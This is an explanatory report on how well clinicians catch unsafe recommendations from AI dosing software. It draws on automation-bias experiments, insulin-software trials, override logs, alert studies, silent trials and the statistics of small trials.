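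Errors that look plausible are much harder to catch. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians short written cases with a diagnosis and advice from a language model. The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), although they learned after each case whether the advice had been right. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. On average they reported less trust in the wrong advice, so they had some sense that it was worse. Most of them were nurses, and they were judging diagnoses, so the result can't be used to estimate how often intensive-care doctors would catch a wrong dose. It does show that clinicians can miss many errors when the errors are not extreme.

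Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them could consult ChatGPT answers in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those with error-free answers, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

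The Imperial doctors also had a reason to be suspicious. The researchers had told them that the software had done well on past records but had not yet been tested on current patients. A hospital that buys a product is more likely to introduce it as proven. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports, from three experiments with invented tissue samples, that people adopt fewer of a system's errors after a warning. The briefing at Imperial may have had the same effect.

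The doctors had no deadline and took about five and a half minutes per patient, which is a long time on a busy ward. It is unclear whether having less time would make them more likely to miss an unsafe dose. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the bias appeared in only about 7% of cases, perhaps too few to show a difference. Time pressure did seem to make the bias more severe, as participants moved closer to the wrong output.

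It probably also helped that every doctor at Imperial wrote down a dose before seeing the software's, whereas many products show the recommendation straight away. The doctors also knew that researchers were recording their answers, and people tend to be more careful when someone is watching.

### Automation bias in prescribing

The clearest evidence on prescribing is older and comes from students. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each case contained one serious error, such as a harmful dose. The prescribing software gave no alerts in some cases and correct alerts in others. In the rest, it failed to flag the error and warned about a safe drug instead.

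| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the real error | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug that the faulty alert had flagged, or would have flagged | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students did much better with correct alerts than with none, but much worse with faulty ones. They had clear instructions to check every alert against a drug reference, which was available on the same screens. Interruptions and more complicated cases did not affect automation bias. Qualified doctors might do better, though the students were close to becoming junior doctors, who write many of a hospital's prescriptions.

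Experienced doctors can use poor advice in ways other than accepting or rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical-care physicians to treat difficult sepsis cases with or without advice from a real model. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw a single recommended treatment. Following every recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 32% of the time.

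The improvement from 47% to 56% could be due to chance, but the gap between 56% and 32% is large. The physicians chose exactly what the model recommended in 27% of cases, compared with 8% without advice, and poor recommendations influenced them about as much as good ones. But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the next level of vasopressor, and those choices were far more often optimal than choices further away. One participant felt that "someone else was watching over me", and so spent longer on the patient.

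Sivaraman and colleagues also tried showing physicians only the treatments to avoid. Physicians who saw these lists chose an optimal treatment 43% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, physicians became less likely to choose it. A screen that lists the doses the software has ruled out can therefore also mislead clinicians if the rule is wrong for that patient.

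These results support the case for the clinician, though the poor advice was mostly second-best treatment, not a dangerous dose. The case is weaker for faults that show only across many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients whom an AI had labelled as likely or unlikely to respond to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the supposed responders and 56% of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group.

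In a second experiment, 118 physicians rated the drug well above zero even though it had no effect. They had some reason to follow the label, since they knew nothing else about the invented disease, but they saw 60 outcomes and did not learn from them that the labels were wrong. A doctor on a ward sees outcomes later and for fewer similar patients, so she is even less likely to notice that software with a badly chosen objective is setting doses slightly too high.

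Agreement with wrong advice is not always automation bias, because clinicians may make the same error without the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw the software's wrong diagnosis gave the same one in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who did not see the software's output matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. These 19 matches weaken the argument that doctors and software fail for different reasons.

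Better warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in AI. Half saw only ChatGPT's answers. The other half also saw its general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Dosing software could use a separate calculation in the same way, for example by showing an amber signal when a dose based on the insulin the patient takes at home disagrees with one based on weight.

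### Ten thousand recommendations

Suppose a hospital's software makes 10,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe. If its doctors behaved like those in the Imperial simulation, the results would be as follows.

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe | 41 or 42 | 8 or 9 |
| 9,950 safe | about 2,890 | about 7,060 |

Only 1.4% of the stops catch an unsafe dose. If each stop takes two minutes to resolve, the doctors spend nearly 100 hours on them. Some of that time is well spent, because a dose that was safe in the simulation was not necessarily the best one, and a doctor may have good reason to prefer another. But if the software usually chooses better doses than the doctor, many of the 2,890 stops make the treatment slightly worse.

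The share of stops that catch an unsafe dose depends heavily on how often the software errs. It falls as the software improves, even if doctors are as good at spotting errors as before. The retrained AI Clinician gave unsafe advice about 1.9% of the time, and at that rate roughly 5% of stops would catch an unsafe dose.

Doctors are unlikely to go on stopping 29% of safe doses once they know this. Signal detection, a standard model in psychology, gives an idea of what might happen if they stopped fewer. It assumes that each dose causes some amount of doubt, and that the doctor stops the dose when her doubt passes a threshold. Doubts about safe and unsafe doses form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The two stop rates then show how far apart the curves are:

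z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.5 standard deviations

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If she raises her threshold until she stops only 5% of safe doses, the same distance implies she would catch about 45% of the unsafe ones. She would then stop about 500 safe doses instead of 2,890, but 27 or 28 unsafe doses would get through instead of 8 or 9. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. To stop fewer safe doses without missing more unsafe ones, she would need better information, such as the patient's measured weight shown beside the dose.

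A safety case that relies on clinicians to catch harmful doses needs an accurate estimate of how many they catch. If a developer used the simulation's 83% when the true figure was 45%, more than three times as many harmful doses would get through as expected.

### From the simulation to the ward

Unsafe advice was far more common in the experiments than it should be in a hospital. A third of the recommendations at Imperial were unsafe, and 12 of the 40 later suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong. In the example above, only one recommendation in 200 is unsafe, which gives doctors much less reason to stay alert. Acceptance rates from real hospital trials don't show whether doctors notice unsafe doses, because a high rate could reflect good software or inattentive review.

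Other differences could make a ward safer than the simulation. The doctors at Imperial made one decision per patient and never saw its effect. On a real ward, a doctor who accepts too much noradrenaline may see the blood pressure climb within minutes and turn the infusion down, so failing to notice an unsafe recommendation needn't lead to a lasting overdose. Doctors wouldn't get such quick feedback with slow-acting drugs such as levothyroxine.

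The Imperial simulation also did not study nurses, who may be the ones to catch the error; a researcher played the only nurse in it. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive-care doctors usually set a blood-pressure target and leave the bedside nurse to adjust the infusion. If software recommends each new rate, a nurse may well see it first, perhaps several times an hour.

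## What acceptance and override rates reveal in real use

Hospitals can log every dosing recommendation and what the nurse or doctor did with it. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians adopt unchanged. It was very high in two trials of insulin software from the same research group in Shanghai. In the 16-patient study by Wang and colleagues, physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%).

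Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of "a high level of confidence in the algorithm's dosing", and Ying and colleagues cite it as evidence of clinical usefulness. It could also mean that the review had become a formality. In the randomised trial, physicians confirmed the doses on their morning rounds and rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for saving time. The system could have saved time because its doses rarely needed correcting or because nobody was checking them.

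The gap between the two figures doesn't show that trust grew over the years, because the randomised trial, though published later, began screening patients in October 2021, almost nine months before the smaller study started. An earlier bedside test by Wang and colleagues is more informative. Endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the software's plans and judged about 70% acceptable, but adopted a relatively low share. After using the system for at least two weeks, they repeated the review and adopted 77.5%, which the paper reports as an increase of 31.25%. Because the review was the same, the increase probably reflects a change in the doctors rather than in the doses. The paper calls this growing trust, which may be right, but the figures don't show whether that trust was justified.

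### Three unknowns behind one number

The acceptance rate depends on three things that a log doesn't record:

acceptance rate = 1 − e × c − (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians override, and f is the share of sound recommendations that they override. Very different values of e, c and f can give the same override rate, as in this invented example.

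| | Good software, careful review | Poor software, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (e) | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong ones overridden (c) | 80% | 10% |
| Sound ones overridden (f) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong doses accepted per 10,000 | 20 | 450 |

The override rate puts an upper limit on how many wrong doses the review corrected. Physicians in the randomised trial overrode eight of the 760 recommendations, so they corrected at most eight wrong doses. If 5% of the recommendations had been wrong, at least 30 of those 38 wrong doses would have reached patients.

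It also suggests that doctors can behave very differently on a ward than in a simulation. The doctors at Imperial College stopped 29% of safe doses. Under the signal-detection model used earlier, doctors with the same ability to tell safe doses from unsafe ones would catch about 20% of unsafe doses if they overrode only 1% of safe ones. The Shanghai endocrinologists may have done much better because they knew the drug and their patients, but their acceptance rate doesn't show whether they did.

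### What nurses changed in intensive care

Larger logs come from intensive care, where nurses adjust insulin infusions many times a day. In *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017) tested LOGIC-Insulin, a program that recommends an infusion rate and when to measure glucose again, in Belgium and the Netherlands. Nurses followed more than 98% of its advice. From this, the researchers reasonably argue that the glucose results came from the software and not from the nurses' own skill.

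The nurses overrode 387 of the program's 20,932 recommendations, changing the rate by less than one unit an hour in 240 cases and by more in 147. Dubois and colleagues classed only 14 of the 147 larger changes as justified, and nurses had made just two of those to avoid hypoglycaemia. That is about one justified large change for every 1,500 recommendations, which supports the case for ending the review of each dose. But the paper doesn't explain how it decided which changes were justified, and the count leaves out any poor advice that the nurses followed.

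The log also does not capture the broadest kind of override, which is to stop using the software. For 80 of the 777 patients in the LOGIC-Insulin group, staff went more than eight hours without using it. The software made no recommendations during those hours, so they did not lower the acceptance rate.

Clinicians can also follow software that they don't believe in. In *Glucose control in intensive care* (2014), Amrein, Kachel and colleagues studied a similar program in Graz and Zurich. In a survey afterwards, 31 of 33 nurses in Graz rated its efficacy favourably, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich, yet nurses at the two hospitals did not differ significantly in how often they overrode it. Only 28% of the Zurich nurses returned the questionnaire, and dissatisfied nurses may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the result is evidence against treating acceptance as a measure of confidence.

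The direction of the overrides reveals more than their number. Nurses in Graz and Zurich overrode 59 of 3,285 doses (1.8%), giving less insulin than the program advised in 54 cases. Some cuts were large, such as from 15 units an hour to 5, and some nurses felt uneasy about the rate. In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations (12%), lowering the insulin in 15 cases and raising it in 8. Nurses probably feared low glucose more than high glucose because low glucose can do harm within the hour.

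Override rates also vary between hospitals that use identical software, and a higher rate does not necessarily mean that the software helps less. Nurses overrode LOGIC-Insulin 3.5% of the time in Amsterdam and 1.3% in Hasselt, yet the program improved most on nurses' unaided results in Amsterdam.

### Tests that could separate good doses from idle review

If clinicians entered their own dose first, even for one randomly chosen recommendation in 20, the log would record how often they gave up a different dose to accept the software's, and how far apart the two doses were. There is some reason to expect that this happens often. When Wang and colleagues asked an expert panel to choose doses independently, the software changed the dose in the same direction as the panel and came within 20% of the panel's dose 81% of the time. Ward physicians who adopt 90% or 99% of recommendations are therefore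 probably accepting some doses they would not have picked. This is often harmless, because 20% of a 10-unit dose is only 2 units and both doses may suit the patient.

Independent reviewers can judge a sample of cases without knowing which dose came from the software. Three specialists did this for 40 cases in the same research programme and preferred the software's plan to the treating physician's 64.2% of the time. When they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later, the figure was 65.8%, almost unchanged. This is better evidence of good dosing than any acceptance rate, but 40 cases are too few to find rare dangers. If one recommendation in 200 were unsafe, a sample of 40 would have an 82% chance of containing none, and reviewers would need about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Errors in the record would also mislead the reviewers.

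Planting known errors is the only one of these methods that directly measures c, the catch rate. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. A hospital could use invented patients in a training copy of its system. It could also plant errors on the live system, provided a separate block stops the pharmacy or the pump from acting on them. If clinicians caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The errors need to be rare, and some must be plausible, or the test will have the same weaknesses as the simulations. Staff should know that the programme exists, which may make them more alert than usual. Each planted error also takes up their time and may delay a real patient's dose.

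None of these tests shows why clinicians don't follow the advice. Campion, May and colleagues (2011) investigated nurses' overrides of insulin software in *Characteristics and effects of nurse dosing over-rides on computer-based intensive insulin therapy*. They combined patient records with an ethnographic study, in which researchers observe people at work.

### Why outcomes after overrides mislead

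Comparing patient outcomes after overrides with outcomes after acceptance is misleading because of confounding. Clinicians override more often for patients who are already doing badly, and those patients have worse outcomes whatever dose they get.

Overriding can appear to raise the risk of harm even when it lowers it, because doctors may override more often for patients who are already at higher risk. Suppose a ward gets 1,000 recommendations, 900 for stable patients and 100 for unstable ones. After an accepted dose, 2% of stable and 20% of unstable patients have hypoglycaemia. Doctors override 1% of the doses for stable patients and 20% of those for unstable patients, and each override halves the risk. Hypoglycaemia then follows about 7% of the 29 overrides and 3.5% of the 971 accepted doses.

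This problem affects a finding that seems to favour the insulin software. Wang and colleagues found in past records that patients' glucose control was worse on average when the dose they received differed from the dose the software would have chosen. The software's doses may have been better. But doctors may also have given unusual doses to patients whose glucose was hard to control, who would have done badly on the software's doses too.

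*Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm*, a before-and-after study, shows that such comparisons can be unstable. Staff departed from the prescribed insulin rate about a fifth of the time under both an old fixed protocol and a new one that adjusted to the patient. If departures were unrelated to hypoglycaemia, they would precede about a fifth of episodes, but they preceded 8% of marked episodes under the old protocol and 40% under the new one. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that staff judgement protected patients in the first period and endangered them in the second, though chance or differences between the patients could explain part of the reversal.

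A bad outcome after an accepted dose may have little to do with the dose. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* examined 254 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia among 4,588 patients on computer-guided insulin. A late glucose measurement contributed to 170 of them (67%). An analyst who saw only the doses and outcomes would blame the software for the effects of these delays.

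Statistical adjustment can balance only factors that the record contains, such as kidney function, and good clinicians often override a dose because of something the record lacks. Randomising which dose the patient receives would solve this problem in cases where the doctor and the software disagree but a second doctor considers both doses safe. Randomising doses that look dangerous would be unethical, so for those a hospital would still need expert review and planted errors.

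### Alerts about doses

Hospitals have a longer record with alerts, the warnings that appear when a clinician's own order looks unsafe. Overriding an alert means keeping the order despite the warning. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which override rates for drug alerts ranged from 46% to 96%. Over three years at one 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017).

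Clinicians accept almost every recommended dose and dismiss most alerts. They may be choosing the quickest option in both cases, but the same pattern would appear if most recommended doses were right and most alerts were wrong.

For alerts, independent review gives some support to the second explanation. Wong, Amato and colleagues examined 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units, including alerts about doses. Two reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, reports that the other 450 or so were six times as likely as the appropriate overrides to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. An earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts also found that most overrides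 were appropriate. It identified seven cases of harm, and harm was more likely after inappropriate overrides, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017).

Frequent false alarms cause problems even when clinicians are right to dismiss them, because people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. This is called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

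More recent figures show that the rate depends strongly on alert design. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in August 2026, covers a specialist hospital that uses three levels of alert.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.9%) |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 (1.0%) |

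Most dose alerts were at the warning level. Across all three levels, the alerts stopped 33% of the prescriptions. Switching off the reminders would raise that figure to 56% without any change in doctors' behavior. Infusion pumps show similar effects. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (September 2026) found very different alert and override rates among hospitals that used their pumps' drug libraries about equally often. It attributes the variation to differences in how the hospitals had set up the libraries.

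Whether clinicians accept an alert also depends on the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed an alert for people whose genes slow the clearance of certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians heeded 96% of these alerts and rheumatologists 43%. The gap probably reflects patients' histories rather than carelessness in rheumatology, since clinicians heeded 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 96% of those for patients who had not. Past tolerance of a drug gives a doctor a reason to dismiss the warning, but it does not prove that the drug is safe.

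The choice of rules also affects how many needless alerts clinicians see. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found that a commercial system produced far more alerts than the hospital's older one, and clinicians overrode a far higher share of them. They found no harm in 43 cases where clinicians overrode an alert about a drug combination the system classed as contraindicated. The study that CRICO describes recommends suppressing alerts that clinicians rightly override. The 2026 hospital study proposes mandatory alerts only for contraindicated drugs, warnings for doses and reminders for low-risk matters.

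Before suppressing a type of alert, a hospital should look at the cases where clinicians heeded it, because those alerts may have prevented overdoses. The alerts that clinicians overrode did not change the prescription, so removing them would not have harmed those patients.

### Training software on overrides

Singh and colleagues, from the company Altitude, propose using overrides to train the software. Their examples concern the choice of drugs for chronic illness, but the idea also applies to doses. If the software recommends 44 units of insulin and the doctor gives 36, the log records the direction and size of her change. A button that offers only "adopt" or "reject", like the one in the 16-patient trial, captures this only if the system also stores the dose the patient received.

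The proposal distinguishes five reasons for an override, because each calls for a different response. The insulin examples here are illustrations.

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the record lacks | The patient is vomiting | Add the missing information to the model's inputs |
| The clinician judges the same facts differently | She prefers a lower dose for a frail patient | Change how the model values doses |
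| Time or staff are short | Nobody is free for an extra glucose check | Leave this case out of the training data |
| A local rule applies | The ward caps first doses | Teach the model the rule |
| The clinician lacks skill or confidence | A junior doctor is afraid to raise the dose | Support the doctor and keep the recommendation |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns. It also estimates each clinician's skill and gives more weight to the choices of skilled ones. In simplified form:

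probability that she prefers her own dose = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of her dose − value of the software's dose)))

The number β is higher for more skilled clinicians. Suppose a clinician's dose is better by 1 point on the model's scale. With a β of 3, she would choose it 95% of the time, so her choice is strong evidence. With a β of 0.5, she would choose it 62% of the time, which is little better than chance. If the model didn't weight choices by skill, it could drop a correct recommendation because most of the staff lacked the confidence to follow it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

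The method's weak point is how it estimates clinicians' skill. It alternates between rating clinicians by how well the current model predicts their choices and retraining the model with those ratings as weights. A doctor who keeps correcting a real fault in the software could therefore look unskilled at first, and her corrections would get less weight in retraining. The paper acknowledges this circularity and proposes checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, but it also acknowledges that the confounding described above affects that check. The company has not yet reported results that validate the method.

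Singh and colleagues list further ways the model could learn clinicians' mistakes. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking provides almost no information, but early in training the model treats her clicks as endorsements. If the most skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting amplifies it. Once the model stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the data that would reveal the mistake are never collected.

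Judging by the insulin logs, this danger appears real for dosing. The researchers judged nine in ten of the larger overrides of LOGIC-Insulin unjustified, and when nurses in Graz and Zurich changed the dose, they nearly always lowered it. Software trained on such overrides without expert review could learn to recommend too little insulin. Nurses would then have less reason to override it, and the acceptance rate would rise while patients' glucose control got worse.

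## What a limited pilot can show, and when to widen or stop it

Clinicians can accept more of the software's dosing recommendations while patients do worse, so a hospital needs evidence other than acceptance rates before it uses the software for more patients or with less review. Developers and hospitals usually gather this evidence in steps, using each one to answer a question the earlier ones left open.

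| Step | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past records | Are the doses close to those of good clinicians? | Does the software cope with live data? |
| Silent running | Do the right data arrive in time, and do the doses look sensible? | What happens to patients who receive those doses? |
| Supervised use in a few patients | Can staff use it, and does anything go badly wrong at once? | Would usual care have worked as well? |
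| Randomised trial | Is average control as good as with usual care? | Does it cause rare harm, or harm in patients the trial excluded? |
| Wider release with monitoring | Does performance hold up, and does rare harm appear? | How would the same patients have done without it? |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (September 2026) sets out a similar path for heart-rhythm drugs, but adds tests on data from other places and later periods before silent running begins. Most research on AI dosing stops well before the end of this path. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, an August 2026 review of drugs with a narrow margin between too low and too high a dose, found mostly retrospective studies from single hospitals and judged the evidence too weak for routine use. The insulin software from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai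 has gone further than most.

### Past records and 15 physicians

Wang and colleagues first tested the system on the part of their 12,981 inpatient records not used in training. Its doses differed from the clinicians' by 1.10 units on average. This shows that the system had learned to dose as the clinicians did, but not that either dose was right.

The researchers then compared the software with 15 physicians on 226 past insulin doses, using the expert panel's choices as the reference. The software's average error was 1.18 units, between those of the senior and junior physicians and close to the 1.27 units of an intermediate group with four to seven years of experience. That 0.09-unit gap is too small to matter to a patient and no bigger than the paper's margin of error for the software's figure. It is therefore safer to conclude that the software dosed about as well as a doctor with several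 years of experience than that it dosed better.

Tests on patient records are cheap, and developers can make them harder without putting anyone at risk. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the data and deleted glucose readings to see how well the model performed. But no patient receives the doses being tested. *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact* used the records of 127 patients on warfarin, an anticoagulant, and found no significant difference between the software and physicians in the time patients would spend in the target range. The software's figure was an estimate from a model of how each patient would have responded.

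### Silent running

Silent running reveals practical faults that don't show up in tidy historical records. A kidney test result may reach the software two hours after the dose was due, or a ward may store weights in a field that the software doesn't read. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring delays, missing data, performance in subgroups, and how often patients fall outside the group the software was built for. If the software can't produce a dose for 12 in 100 patients because their weight is missing, the hospital can find this out before anyone relies on the software.

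The clearest examples come from outside dosing. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the heart services. Staff could not see the predictions, and the researchers scored them month by month against the actual stays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that hid its software's output from radiologists, then used the findings to choose settings and prepare a safety case.

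A hidden dose recommendation is harder to score than a hidden prediction. The model's predictions didn't affect how long the children stayed, so the researchers could compare the predicted stays with the actual ones. If dosing software silently recommends 30 units of insulin and the patient receives 24, the next glucose reading reflects the 24 units. A reading of 4.2 mmol/L suggests that 30 would have been too much. A reading of 13 suggests that 24 was too little, but doesn't show that 30 would have been right.

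Silent running is therefore better at finding bad doses than at confirming good ones. For the 80 kg patient recorded as 180 kg, the log would contain the software's recommendation of 72 units and the 32 units prescribed by a doctor who knew his real weight. A reviewer could trace the difference to the wrong weight while no patient was at risk. A hospital that reviewed only its largest disagreements would find many such errors with little work, but it would miss those that the doctor also made.

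Hospitals do not yet have a standard way to run silent trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that these trials have received less attention than laboratory development or clinical trials. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is drafting guidance. Its leader, Associate Professor McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

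Wang and colleagues don't report a silent stage. Their software began showing doses on the hospital's ordering screen in November 2021, about six months before the bedside review of 40 plans. Specialists reviewed every plan, which gave the patients protection similar to that of a silent stage. But the plans covered only 20 patients, too few to show how often data go missing across a hospital.

### Sixteen patients and no control group

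Between June and October 2022, the software guided insulin dosing for 16 inpatients for up to five days, with a physician confirming the doses twice a day. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24. Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the software. The patients were in hospital to lower their glucose, and they ate standard meals, had their glucose measured seven times a day and were cared for on a specialist ward. In calculating the sample size, Wang and colleagues assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from about 11 mmol/L. With the software, it fell by the same amount.

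The trial showed that the software could read live data and produce doses that physicians were willing to give, with no obvious harm within five days. Wang and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept and call for larger ones.

### 149 patients in three hospitals

Ying and colleagues randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals. The software recommended doses for 75 of them, and endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience chose doses for the other 74. All the patients wore glucose sensors for five days, but neither they nor their doctors used the readings. Glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0).

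This was a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin here was 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the interval is −2.7 points, about 39 minutes, so the software passed. Because the interval includes zero, the trial doesn't show that the software was better. With a margin of 2 points, or 29 minutes, the software would have failed on the same data. Losing 86 minutes a day probably matters little over five days in hospital, but it could matter to someone who uses the software for 20 years.

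The selection of patients limits the result more than the choice of margin does. The researchers screened 305 people and enrolled about half. They excluded pregnant women, patients who had surgery during their stay, and patients with acute complications of diabetes, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or a body mass index of 45 or more. They also acknowledge that the trial didn't cover patients on steroids, on medical nutrition such as tube feeding, or with high glucose caused by acute illness. Such patients are common on general wards, and their insulin is often the hardest to dose.

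The software also never chose a patient's first dose. Endocrinologists set the starting regimen the day before it took over, so the trial didn't test the weight-based calculation that turned 32 units into 72. Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* describes a further registered randomised trial with 140 patients. It would extend testing to general wards, though doctors there may be less likely than endocrinologists to notice a poor recommendation.

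The two Shanghai trials may have tested different versions of the software, because they overlapped and Ying and colleagues cite a different pilot, published in 2023, as the forerunner of theirs. A hospital considering such a product should ask which version produced each result.

Other trials of insulin software provide no more reason for confidence. Rodrigues and colleagues found seven randomised trials up to July 2026, including one in which six adults used the software for a week. They conclude that the systems appear safe but warn that the trials were small and short.

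### How much harm zero events can hide

A trial in which nobody came to harm still leaves room for a substantial risk. If each patient independently has a probability p of a harmful event, the chance that none of n patients has one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher risk would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

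p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Patients, none with the event | Risk could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17%, or about 1 in 6 |
| 75 | 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 80 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

For 16 patients the shortcut gives 19%, and the exact formula gives 17%. The first two rows match the two insulin trials, in which nobody on the software had severe hypoglycaemia. The third row matches the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot and applies to any fault that never appeared in that phase. The true risks may be far lower, but there were too few patients to establish that.

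One event among 3,000 patients raises the upper bound on the event rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Bringing it back to 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 patients in total, with no further events. If 1% of patients have severe hypoglycaemia under usual care, a trial comparing the software with usual care needs about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the software doubles the rate.

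One ward that treats 20 new patients a week would need almost three years to reach 3,000. Thirty such wards would need five weeks, so hospitals have good reason to pool their reports. Silent running can also quickly supply enough cases to check for faults that are visible in the dose itself. If reviewers check the silent doses of 3,000 patients and find none that is ten times too high, such errors probably affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, and nobody has been exposed to them. This works only for doses that reviewers can recognise as wrong, and only while the software and its data sources stay the same.

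### Why ten doses are not ten patients

The randomised trial produced 760 recommendations for only 75 patients, about ten each, so the recommendations were not independent tests. A developer therefore cannot divide 3 by 760 and claim that the risk of a harmful dose is below 0.4%.

If a patient's weight is wrong in the record, it is wrong every day, and all ten doses may be too high. Ten safe doses for a patient with a correct weight are likewise closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A standard correction estimates how many independent observations the doses are worth:

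effective number = number of doses ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of doses per patient. The correlation ρ ranges from 0, when errors are independent across a patient's doses, to 1, when a patient's doses are either all right or all wrong.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 760 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | about 137 | 2.2% |
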